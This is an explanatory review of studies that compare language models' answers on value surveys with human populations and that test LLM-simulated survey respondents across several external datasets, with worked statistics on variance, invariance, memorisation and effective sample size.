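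Swedes might match the models better only because Sweden has more people from groups that match them better in every country, such as graduates. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to have the same mix of social characteristics as the whole survey. The differences between countries hardly shrank. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4.

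The researchers then tried to predict each person's similarity score from their country and 15 social characteristics. Country alone explained between 7.3% of the variation, for Mistral Large, and 27.8%, for Claude Opus 4.6. This was about as much as, or more than, the 15 characteristics explained together. Country and characteristics combined explained the most, but still less than half of the variation for every model. Two Swedes of the same age, religion and income can therefore differ a good deal in how closely a model matches them.

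The result changed when the researchers used only 21 of the questions, a short form of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each question describes an imaginary person by what that person finds important, and respondents say how similar they are to that person. Country explained much less on these questions for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to the social characteristics. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained far more than the social characteristics.

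Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the full set of questions reflect a country's political climate and media. The full set covers topics such as European unification and adoption by gay couples, whereas the portraits are more abstract. This explanation seems right, if incomplete. Whether nationality or social position matters more depends on the questions, so researchers can't choose a reference population separately from the survey instrument.

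### Chinese and American models, Chinese and American people

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten models from American companies and ten from Chinese companies, and compared the answers with those of people in China and the United States.

| | Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 36 statements about moral concerns | 19 actions, from "never" to "always" justifiable |
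| Chinese respondents | 517 | 2,808 |
| American respondents | 515 | 2,357 |
| Models' extra similarity to Americans | about 0.18 | about 0.30 |

The researchers rescaled each respondent's ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compared them using cosine similarity, which for these rescaled ratings equals correlation. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a model and a person agree on which items to rate higher or lower. Rescaling keeps a general tendency to give high ratings from affecting the result, but it also means that a model can score 1 even if it rates every action as more acceptable than the person does.

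On both questionnaires, the models' answers were more similar to Americans' than to Chinese people's. The developer's country made almost no difference. On the World Values Survey, the extra similarity to Americans was about 0.32 for American models and 0.29 for Chinese ones. On the moral questionnaire, the two groups of models did not differ significantly. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the models that they were Chinese, reduced the extra similarity to Americans only slightly. The main World Values Survey comparison excludes five models because they refused to answer some items, such as whether abortion is justifiable.

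The agreement between the questionnaires is good evidence for the direction of the gap, partly because different items produced the gap in each. On the moral questionnaire, items about caring for others contributed most. Americans and the models rated these highly, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings, and removing these items cut the gap by about a third. On the World Values Survey, the largest contributions came from items on homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and wrongly claiming government benefits. However, a different sample of people answered each questionnaire, so the difference between 0.18 and 0.30 could come from the items or the respondents.

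Haslett and colleagues compared the average Chinese ratings on the moral questionnaire with the ratings of individual people, and found that the average matched individual Americans slightly better than individual Chinese respondents. A likely reason is that the Chinese respondents varied more among themselves, so any set of ratings, including their own average, would fit them less well. If so, some of the models' apparent closeness to Americans could be due to this difference in variation between the human samples.

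The researchers tested whether this could explain the whole gap. It couldn't, because each of the 20 models leaned further towards Americans than the Chinese average did. Without this check, a reader couldn't have known how much of the 0.18 came from the models.

### Closest to the West, but outside the human range

The finding that models resemble Western populations predates most of the models discussed above. *Which Humans?*, a Harvard University study, treated a model as if it were another country in the World Values Survey. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* that the model's answers were closest to those of Western societies. *The 3 AI Problem* (2025) describes a 2024 paper that placed GPT models' answers among those of English-speaking Protestant countries and far from those of the Philippines or Nigeria.

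These results identify the population whose responses are closest to a model's, but the two sets of responses may still differ greatly. Haslett and colleagues' result has the same limit, since a model's responses can be closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people without being close to either.

In 2026 The Economist gave World Values Survey questions to 25 leading models and placed them on a map that positions countries by their values. Its axes run from traditional to secular values and from "survival" (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (an emphasis on personal freedom). According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), which quotes the article at length, most models were in the same secular, self-expressive quarter as the Western democracies, but generally further out than those countries. Condensed concepts' *Measuring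 the social, ethical, and political values of different AI models* notes that only a few were close to the English-speaking countries.

When a model falls outside the range of all the countries, for example by being more secular than any of them, the choice of country doesn't affect the direction of the gap. This is the strongest form of the claim that the researcher in the gun-law example could make. It doesn't extend to every model. Grok was also high on self-expression, but more traditional than nearly all the countries. Models from companies in different countries can also have similar positions. Tunguz points out that the two models furthest towards self-expression, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, were close together on the map.

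The map can make models look stranger than they are, because each country's point is an average over people who disagree. In the most secular country, some people are devout and many are more secular than the average. A model's point comes from only one set of answers, which isn't averaged with anyone else's. A Swede who gave the secular answer to every question would also land outside the range of the countries. So the map shows that most models are far from national averages, but not how many people answer as they do.

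The Economist also compared the models with American voters, using questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll. Most models leaned left when questioned in English, and all were closer to Joe Biden's voters than to Donald Trump's. The voters' answers came from 2020, about six years before the models were tested. Changes in opinion since then probably wouldn't reverse such a large difference between the parties' voters, but they could easily change how far a model appears to be from either group.

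## Simulated respondents tested on several surveys

Each additional survey is a new test of how well a model simulates respondents. When a researcher moves from an American survey to a Lithuanian one, the model has to answer as different people, usually on new items, and it can do well on the first survey and badly on the second. Comparing a model's default answer with another human sample doesn't test the model again, because the answer stays the same.

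### From a profile to an answer

Researchers build a simulated respondent from demographics by turning the codes in a survey's data file into sentences. Wang did this with 20 facts about each person in the European Social Survey, including country, age, income, marital status and political position. Gender code 2, for instance, became "I am female". The model read the paragraph of facts, one survey item and the answer scale, and had to reply with a single number. It answered as the person in half the runs and predicted how a person with that background would respond in the other half.

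Researchers can also simulate a person from their earlier answers. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (a different Wang; 2026) gave models one person's answers to every item of one questionnaire and asked the models to fill in another questionnaire as that person.

The researcher can then compare totals, group differences, individuals, or the correlations between answers, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans want stricter gun laws, in a survey with equal numbers of each. A simulation that reverses the two figures still gets the total of 50% right. Another might get both groups' percentages right but give the answers to the wrong people within each group. A third might match the percentages on every item without reproducing the correlation between wanting stricter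 gun laws and wanting higher taxes.

### The first claim and the reply

*Out of One, Many* (2023) made "silicon samples" a research programme. Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3 backstories based on real respondents to the American National Election Studies. They reported that the model's answers to a set of political items correlated with each other in much the same way as people's answers did.

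In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT answer as Americans described in the prompt and rate social and political groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but individual ratings varied too little, and the ratings changed with the wording of the prompt. Regressions estimating how much a characteristic such as party shifts a rating often gave different results for ChatGPT's ratings than for human ones. Once the prompt included party and ideology, the other demographic facts added little.

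Too little variation in simulated answers can exaggerate the relationship between party and opinion. Suppose Democrats rate a group at 70 on average and Republicans at 30, with a standard deviation of 20 within each party. The correlation between party and rating is then 0.71. If a simulation keeps both averages but shrinks the standard deviation within each party to 5, the correlation rises to 0.97. A researcher would conclude that party almost completely determines the rating and that almost no Republicans like the group.

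Both studies were about American politics and used OpenAI models that are now obsolete. One reads as encouraging and the other as a warning, partly because they emphasised different comparisons.

### Group differences in North American surveys

Pew's test of digital twins in September 2026 found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

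Part of this may come from how the researchers collected the answers. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which tested simulated respondents on two American surveys, points out that Pew drew one answer per respondent, and that this can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity. Suppose 70% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats agree with a statement. If a model knows only each person's party and gives its single best guess, all the Republicans agree and none of the Democrats do, so the gap grows from 30 points to 100. If the true figures are 80% and 60%, the model has everyone agree, and the 20-point gap disappears.

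This wouldn't happen if a model sampled its answers with the right probabilities. But post-trained models often put nearly all their probability on one option, so a single draw usually returns that option.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. Errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

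The survey average is a harder baseline to beat than it seems, because most groups differ little on most questions. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) measures how many members of a group a pollster would have to interview to estimate the group's answers as accurately as the survey average does. The number was 36 for 20 groups in the General Social Survey. On an evenly split question, a random sample of that size has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. For Democrats, Republicans and independents in a set of new polls, the number was 11, which gives a standard error of about 15 points, because parties differ more.

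A model can also be less accurate than the average even when it estimates the difference between groups well. If two groups are at 45% and 55%, the average of 50% is wrong by 5 points for each. A model that puts them at 57% and 67% has the difference exactly right but is wrong by 12 points for both. One remedy is to give the model the overall result and ask it only to adjust that figure for each group. On the new polls, this raised the worth of Qwen3.8-27B's estimates to 20 respondents and Mistral Small's to 14, compared with 11 for repeating the overall result. The three smallest models scored between 3 and 9, so their adjustments were worse than leaving the overall result unchanged.

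In Ratto's surveys, the models got the differences between groups wrong too, so their errors weren't only a uniform shift across groups. They understated differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions, they entirely missed real differences in access to services and other lived experience.

### Thirty European countries

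Wang asked where a simulation's apparent knowledge of a population comes from. The study used 42 items from the European Social Survey and 685 respondents in each of 30 countries. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small and about two years old, so current models may make errors of a different size. The design is still the most informative in this area, because Wang added facts to the profiles, took facts out, and measured what each one contributed.

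For each item, Wang calculated the average answer in every country, for people and for the simulation, and correlated the two across the 30 countries. These are the medians over the 42 items for Qwen:

| What the profile included | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 facts | 0.44 |

The country's name accounted for nearly all of the accuracy in ranking countries. Adding income, education and politics made the ranking slightly worse, and including household income lowered the correlation even on items about income. Wang concludes that the name triggers a single assumption about the country, and that details about the person don't change it.

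One experiment fits this conclusion less well. Wang gave every respondent the wrong country and left the rest of the profile unchanged. On items with a straightforward scale, the correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.34, compared with 0.40 when the prompt named no country, so the model was clearly using the name. But the answers hardly resembled those of the named country, as they should have if the name alone determined them. Other facts in the profile still carried some information about the real country, so the conflicting information may have pulled the answers toward both countries.

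The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals' answers than countries' answers. Within a country, the median correlation between a person's answer and the simulated one never exceeded 0.03, while an ordinary regression on five demographic variables reached 0.21. When Wang ran the same profiles twice, 95% of the variation among simulated respondents from one country was random variation between runs. The simulated answers were also only about 60% as spread out as the human answers.

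Success in simulating a country's average answers also did not predict success in simulating its individual respondents. Switzerland's 42 average answers correlated with the simulated ones at 0.91 and Israel's at 0.75, but the individual correlation was only 0.01 in Switzerland and 0.08 in Israel, the highest of any country.

Wang predicted each country's average answers more accurately without a language model, by averaging the answers of its regional neighbours. This method ranked the countries about as well as the simulation did, but its typical error was 5.6% of the scale, compared with 18% for the simulation. So if Norway and Denmark have already been surveyed, their results would predict Sweden's average answers better than this simulation would.

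When Wang pooled all the items into one calculation, the correlation was 0.82, which overstates how well the models match people. The items have scales of different lengths, and both people and models give higher numbers on a scale from 0 to 10 than on one from 1 to 4. The pooled correlation mostly reflects this difference, so the median of 0.44 is the better measure.

### Which errors recur

Some errors recur across several surveys. Simulated answers vary too little in both Bisbee and colleagues' study and Wang's. Pew found large errors for Republicans, as did Huang and Lee in a separate analysis, where all three models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. On the vaccine safety question, each step towards the Republican end of a seven-point party scale added 0.05 to 0.19 answer categories to the expected error, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that adds up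 to more than one category between the strongest Democrats and the strongest Republicans. Pew also found larger errors for Black adults, which matches Ratto's finding for racial and ethnic minorities.

The direction of the errors is much less consistent. Ratto found compression on some topics and exaggeration on others, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), published by the survey company Verasight, found that synthetic samples also failed to match human response patterns on non-political questions.

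Because the direction of the error depends on the topic and the model, a correction estimated on one survey may make the next one worse. Subtracting a fixed 8 points would work only if models always made Republicans 8 points too conservative. Errors on one survey do still indicate which groups to check first on the next.

Wang and Ratto may also have found the same weakness. Wang's simulation ranked countries most accurately on trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, at around 0.80, and poorly on income, health and safety. Wang suggests, after seeing the results, that the model reproduces what is publicly said about a country rather than what its residents report about their own lives. In Ratto's study, the simulation erased differences in access to services, which would fit that explanation, though neither study set out to test it.

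### Whether an item measures the same thing in people and in a simulation

Measurement invariance, which did not hold between base and post-trained models in Plisiecki and colleagues' study, can also fail between people and simulated respondents. Psychologists usually state the condition with a simple model of how a person answers an item:

answer = τ + λ · η + noise

Here η is the person's level of whatever the item is meant to measure, such as tolerance. The loading λ is how much the answer changes when η rises by one unit, and the intercept τ is the answer expected when η is zero.

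The weakest form of invariance requires the same items to belong together in both populations. The next form also requires each item to have the same λ in both, which allows a researcher to compare correlations and regression slopes. Comparing averages requires the same τ as well, because otherwise two populations with the same tolerance could have different average answers.

In Wang's results, the simulated ranking of countries on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish correlated with the real one at −0.82. A high number on this item meant disagreement, but the prompt gave the scale only as digits. A model could correctly associate a country with tolerance and still get the ranking backwards by treating higher numbers as more tolerant. In the equation, λ has the opposite sign for the simulation.

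Ten of the 11 items with a reversed ranking had scales of this kind. Wang then repeated 22 of the items with the two ends of the scale described in words. Naming the country now improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 backwards-scaled items in the main analysis, and on all the others. The same change had a similar effect in Llama. Two studies that give the same model the same items could therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one includes labels such as "agree strongly".

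The simulation also gave higher numbers than people in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and up to 1.40 in Bulgaria. The averages alone don't show whether the simulation misjudged all these populations or the gap reflects a difference in τ, a habit of choosing higher numbers whatever the question.

### Correlations between one questionnaire and another

Simulated respondents can match a population's answers to each item without matching the correlations between items. Suppose that in two populations, half of the people say yes to each of two questions. In the first, 40% say yes to both, 40% say no to both and the other 20% say yes to only one, so the answers correlate at 0.60. In the second, each of the four combinations of answers accounts for 25% of people, so the correlation is zero. Comparing percentages item by item would show no difference between the two populations.

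*Beyond Marginal Distributions* makes this argument using the World Values Survey. It compares two ways of making a model answer like a demographic group: describing the group in the prompt and training the model further on the group's answers. Further training brought the percentages giving each answer closer to the human percentages, but neither method fully reproduced the correlations between items. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, reached a similar conclusion from 28 models and 52 attitude items in the 2024 General Social Survey.

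Lee and Wang got a more encouraging result by starting from people's own answers. Their panel of 2,058 people had completed 15 psychological instruments on personality, values, thinking style and other topics. For each pair of instruments, they took 40 people, gave the model each person's answers to the first, and had it complete the second. They correlated the real scores on the first with the simulated scores on the second, and compared this with the correlation in the human panel.

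| Model | Agreement with human correlations, across 139 pairs | Pairs with the correct sign | Average error in the correlation | Average agreement with the individual's real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 | 87% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 86% | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.70 | 83% | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The results in the first column are better than they look, because a sample of 40 people is small. The correlations among 40 real people agree with those in the full panel at only 0.81, so even a perfect simulation of the 40 could not have scored much higher.

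The models' errors in the third column, 0.19 to 0.30, are large given how little many of the human correlations vary. More than half the pairs combine loosely related instruments, and the human correlations for these pairs have a standard deviation of 0.15, so guessing their average every time would give an average error of less than 0.15. The small samples explain part of the models' error, since even a perfect simulation would be off by roughly 0.12, but the models often get the sign of a correlation right and its strength badly wrong. A researcher could use them to guess which questionnaires are related, but not to plan how many people a study needs.

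The low individual agreement of 0.15 to 0.21 is reasonable because most of the instruments were weakly related. If two scores correlate at 0.20 among people, a straight-line prediction of the second from the first can't correlate with the real one above 0.20. When Lee and Wang gave Llama a person's answers to 14 instruments instead of one, the average agreement rose to 0.42, and to 0.82 for conscientiousness. That is far above anything in Wang's European study, although the model was also ten times larger and the items were different. Earlier answers seem to contain information about a person that demographics lack.

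However, a simulated correlation can depend on which trait the model infers from the other. Among people, the correlation between empathy and conscientiousness is the same whichever the researcher measures first. In Qwen, it was +0.63 when the model inferred conscientiousness from answers about empathy, and −0.41 when it inferred empathy from answers about conscientiousness. Across 27 pairs tested both ways, the results in the two directions correlated at only 0.14 for Qwen, compared with 0.67 for Gemma and 0.72 for Llama. A study that tests only one direction may therefore report a relationship that the reverse test would contradict.

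### A workplace survey in Lithuanian

The most thorough test of structure, *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a small human sample of 263 respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them complete 68 items on engagement, job performance and attitudes to change at work. They calculated one score from six comparisons with the human data: the answers to each item, the correlations, reliability, group differences and two checks on how the scales relate to each other.

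The best model scored 0.81, and a statistical generator that copies the distributions and correlations of other employees' answers without processing any language scored 0.82. The real answers of the 100 people being simulated scored 0.89. A simple classifier could almost always tell a model's answers from human ones.

The models did get some group differences about right. When the researchers changed only the job role on a profile from manager to non-manager or back, the answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the human difference of 0.46. For education, the answers moved by 0.33, compared with a human difference of 0.44. The human differences are uncertain, because a sample of this size can typically detect only differences of about 0.45 or more.

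The relationships between scales were less accurate. The researchers tested seven possible indirect effects, in which one thing affects another through a third, as when attitudes to change affect performance through engagement. They chose effects that were not detectable among the employees, but four of the seven were statistically significant in the simulated data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe the simulated respondents as too coherent, which they note also inflates reliability statistics. A company that piloted a questionnaire on such respondents could conclude that its scales work and its theory is right when data from real employees would support neither conclusion.

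A regression fitted to simulated answers predicted real people's answers less accurately than predicting the average answer for everyone. Its R², the share of variation explained, was −0.14, compared with 0.28 for the same method fitted to human answers.

The study also compared answers in Lithuanian and English. The same simulated employee's answers differed by 0.26 points per item on average, on a five-point scale, and correlated at 0.89. To interpret this difference, a researcher has to know how much the answers change between two runs in the same language. If two Lithuanian runs differed by 0.20 points, the language would account for little of the 0.26. Wang found that nearly all the variation within a country was noise between runs, so this correction isn't minor. The language comparison also doesn't test measurement invariance between Lithuanian and English speakers, because no English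 speakers took the survey.

### Synthetic samples that reproduce themselves

Researchers can reduce noise between runs, and Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested what happens when they do. According to *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary from the research centre that published the paper, they repeated a 123-variable survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

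They generated the synthetic respondents in three ways and checked how often the results of one wave held up in another.

| How the sample was produced | Average consistency across waves |
|---|---|
| All respondents in one prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas first, then a larger sample based on it | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

With the third method, the synthetic samples were about as repeatable as the human ones. Their agreement with the human answers improved much less, and stayed below 0.50 on average in nearly every synthetic condition.

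This is to be expected if the improvement comes from the recipe. A method that starts by spreading personas across a wide range will produce similar samples every week, whether or not real shoppers vary in the same way. Demographics and broad preferences were the most repeatable parts of the survey. Multi-item scales and relationships between variables were much less repeatable, and these are the results a marketing researcher would most want from a survey.

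All three human samples came from Prolific, so the study measures how much the synthetic samples differ from Prolific's volunteers rather than from the public. The comparison is still the right one for a company that would otherwise have run a Prolific survey, which is presumably true of many.

### What carries over to default answers

We can't infer a model's default answers from its errors about other people. The large errors for Republicans could arise because the model gave them its own left-leaning answers, or because it gave them stereotyped conservative views. Huang and Lee's comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it used absolute errors, which don't show whether a guess was too liberal or too conservative. Smith's finding that digital twins exaggerated differences between groups fits stereotyping better, because a model that gave everyone its own answers would make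 the groups look more alike.

The spread of answers doesn't carry over either. Lee and Wang also had Llama 3.1 70B complete a six-item scale without any persona. It chose the middle option 60% of the time and never used the second or fourth of the five options. When it answered as 40 different people, it used nearly the full scale, as the human panel did. The answers without a persona all come from one model, so there is no reason to expect them to vary as much as a population's. They also can't be correlated across respondents, because there is only one. To study the structure of default answers, researchers have to compare many models, as Plisiecki and colleagues did, or many runs of one model, where much of the variation is noise.

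Problems with reading the questionnaire probably also affect models answering without a persona, although Wang tested only simulated respondents. A model that misreads an unlabeled scale from 1 to 5 when simulating a Swede may well misread it without a persona too. Describing the ends of the scale in words takes only a few tokens and removes the doubt about how the model read it.

Lee and Wang's result also makes convergent validity harder to interpret for default answers. The models they tested could often infer from a person's answers to one questionnaire which way that person would lean on another. A model with this ability could give matching default answers to two gun control questionnaires because it has learned which answers usually go together in people, and the match would look the same as if the model had an attitude of its own.

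## Why a finding is checked on external datasets

A finding from one survey may depend on something peculiar to that survey, so researchers check it on an external dataset, a survey that played no part in producing the finding. The researchers may have tuned the prompt and settings to the original survey, the model may have memorised its published results, or its items or sample of people may be unusual. These problems would recur, and could go unnoticed, if researchers only repeated the original survey with the same method.

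Unusual items can go unnoticed even in a large collection. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* that one of the Pew surveys in OpinionQA is about firearms, so a model with odd answers about guns would make a whole survey's worth of errors on one topic. An unusual sample can also mislead, since two polls of the same population can differ by more than chance.

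### Settings tuned to one survey

Anyone who simulates respondents has to choose a model, a temperature, how much to tell the model about each person, and whether to ask the items together or one at a time. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) used 252 combinations of these choices to simulate the same 85 people, who had completed one scale on whether people get what they deserve and another on their gut feelings towards Black and white Americans.

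Among the human respondents, the two scores correlated at 0.26. Among the simulated respondents, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest match, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, prompted with full demographic details and one item at a time. The correlation was −0.18 when the temperature was raised to 1.5 and 0.00 when it was lowered to 0.5.

A researcher who tried many combinations of settings and reported only the best would seem to have a good simulation. To test whether such a choice would hold up, Cummins split the 85 people in half and picked the best combination on one half. On that half, the simulated correlation was 0.169 and the human correlation was 0.165. On the other half, the same settings gave −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. Part of this failure arose because the human correlation itself differed by 0.19 between the two groups of about 42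 people, so the close match on the first half was mostly luck.

The procedure worked better with more data. Cummins also repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' original study of silicon samples to test whether a simulation reproduces the pattern of associations among 11 items. The repeat used 500 respondents to the 2016 American National Election Study and 66 combinations of settings. Agreement with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across the 53 combinations that gave usable results, compared with 0.72 in the original study. The settings that did best on half of the respondents scored 0.88 on that half and 0.80 on the other.

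Splitting one survey cannot replace using a second one, because settings that work best on one survey can do poorly on another. In the election study, GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.5 with full demographic details performed best. On the two psychological scales, that combination did worse than most of the others.

### Published results in the training data

Survey organisations publish their results online, where developers collect training data. A model that has memorised a published percentage can repeat it without being able to estimate the answer to a new question.

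*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* found that Claude Fable 5.2's estimates on 21 items from the General Social Survey (GSS) were as accurate as interviewing 345 randomly chosen people. On six other survey programmes, its estimates were only as accurate as interviewing between 13 and 79 people. Memorisation is a likely reason for the gap, because GSS results are so widely cited, though the GSS items may simply have been easier. A study that used only the GSS would have made the model look more than four times as useful as it was on any of the other six programmes.

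The researchers then used 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after all 16 models they tested had been trained. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the older surveys, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Memorisation can therefore inflate a particular score without changing which models do best. Scores were higher on the new polls, at 7 to 49 people compared with 6 to 23. This doesn't rule out memorisation on the older surveys, because most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model was more accurate.

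Asking a model what it remembers is a weaker test. Huang and Lee asked three models for the published GSS figures, ten times per item, and every answer was that the model didn't recall them. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), three models also declined all 180 requests. But when two of them had to give their best recollection, their average errors were 0.54 and 1.57 percentage points lower than with a neutral prompt. The models may have partly memorized the results, or the survey's name and year may have helped them estimate better.

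*Plausible but Not Valid* tested whether 37 models could reproduce the wording of its Lithuanian items. The highest recall rate was 4.7%, and recall was unrelated to how well a model simulated employees. Memorized wording therefore does not explain the ranking of models, but a model can learn a survey's results without memorizing its exact wording.

Some researchers check the predictions for signs of memorisation. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) argues that a model repeating memorised figures should be almost exactly right about each country, and varies the information in the prompt to see how the predictions change. Such checks are less necessary with newer data. Ahnert and colleagues added a survey on the 2025 German election to one from 2017 because the older results might have leaked into the training data.

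### The steps of an external test

The order of the steps matters, because a researcher who has seen the new results can adjust earlier choices to fit them.

1. The researcher fixes the method, including the model version, prompt, settings and score.
2. They choose surveys that nobody used to develop the method. Surveys from another pollster, or from after the model's training, make the test harder.
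3. They match items by meaning, since two items can share most of their words and still ask different things.
4. They put the answer scales on one footing. A common formula is (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option), which turns a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 into 0.75 and a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 into 0.70. Scales that run the opposite way have to be reversed first.
5. They state the expected direction, such as "the model will favour stricter gun laws more than the public does", and what result would count against it.
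6. They report every survey separately, including those that contradict the finding.
7. They pool the surveys into an overall result.

Pooling comes last because an average can differ from the result of every survey in it. If a model is 12 points above the public on one survey, 10 above on another and 13 below on a third, the average is 3 points above. A reader who saw only the average would think the model was close to the public.

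Making different scales comparable can also discard information, for example when a researcher keeps only the most common answer. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Bangladesh, where the share of people calling army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. "Very bad" was still the most common answer, so this method would have recorded no change. The paper instead compares whole distributions and divides the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale.

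### Searching 17,828 surveys for matching questions

The GSS has asked most of its questions in only one or two years. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, built a model to fill in the missing years. A language model converts the text of each question into numbers, and a smaller network learns how particular people in particular years answered. They reduced every question to two options and trained the network on 68,846 people's answers from 1972 to 2021.

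When Kim and Lee hid some years' answers to a question and had the model predict them, the predicted shares correlated with the real ones at more than 0.98. Some of this accuracy came from related questions asked in the same year, since the correlation fell to 0.94 when they hid whole groups of related questions. For questions the model had never seen in any year, the correlation was 0.68.

Hiding GSS answers can't test the model's predictions for years in which the GSS never asked the question. Kim and Lee therefore searched 17,828 national surveys, containing 643,283 questions, in the Roper Center's archive of American polls. They used a language model to measure how similar each archived question was to each GSS question, and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85. Two questions can score high just because they share a topic, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether each pair asked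 the same thing. Finally, they reduced the archived answers to the same two options as the GSS answers.

| Comparison | Matched results | Rank correlation | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS and other polls, same year | 579 | 0.82 | 11.2 points |
| Model and other polls, years with GSS answers | 579 | 0.81 | 11.3 points |
| Model and other polls, years without GSS answers | 624 | 0.79 | 12.0 points |

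The model's agreement with survey results fell from 0.98 inside the GSS to 0.81 outside it, but the GSS itself agreed with the other polls at only 0.82, so the model was almost as close to them as real GSS answers were. It did nearly as well in years when the GSS hadn't asked the question. For example, in 1996 the GSS stopped asking about busing Black and white children to each other's schools. Gallup asked a closely matching question in 2019, and the model's prediction for that year was close to Gallup's result.

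The test is not very sensitive, however. National polls that asked the same question in the same year differed by 11 points on average, while sampling error would account for only about 3. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in wording and answer options, and from reducing the answers to two. On confidence in Congress, for instance, "a great deal" is one answer, and "only some" and "hardly any" are combined into the other. With this much noise, a model whose error was a few points larger would have scored about the same.

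### Five surveys can count as one and a half

Testing a finding on five surveys sounds five times as convincing as testing it on one. This would be true only if the errors in the five surveys were unrelated. If each survey's error has the same variance σ², and every pair of errors correlates at r, the variance of the average error is:

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With unrelated errors it would be σ²/n. The effective number of surveys is the number of unrelated surveys that would give the same precision:

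effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five surveys whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 1.47.

| Number of surveys | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If each survey typically misjudges the gap between a model and the public by 5 points, averaging five surveys with unrelated errors would reduce the error to 2.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is still off by 4.1 points, and adding more surveys can't bring that below 3.9. Two surveys whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 give a more accurate average than any number with a correlation of 0.6, so it is better to choose surveys that differ than to collect many similar ones.

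Errors correlate when surveys share a cause of error. A model that tends to pick the first option will do so on every survey that uses the same option order. Datasets can also overlap. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, for example, both draw on Pew's surveys. The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, because five surveys are too few to estimate it precisely. The formula also treats all the surveys as equally accurate and equally related, which they rarely are.

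The same arithmetic applies to testing more models on one survey. According to *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, combining two equally accurate models multiplies the worth of one by 2 / (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is the formula above with n = 2. The combined estimates of the 16 models on the older surveys were worth 25 people, compared with 23 for the best model alone. They would have been worth 207 if the models' errors had been unrelated. When the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

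### Verdicts that changed with the dataset

Saha and colleagues tested whether models can accurately estimate how a country's opinions have changed. They collected 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries, with each pair covering the same question in an earlier and a later year. The results came from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats its surveys on topics such as religion and work about once a decade. The models estimated the response percentages for both years.

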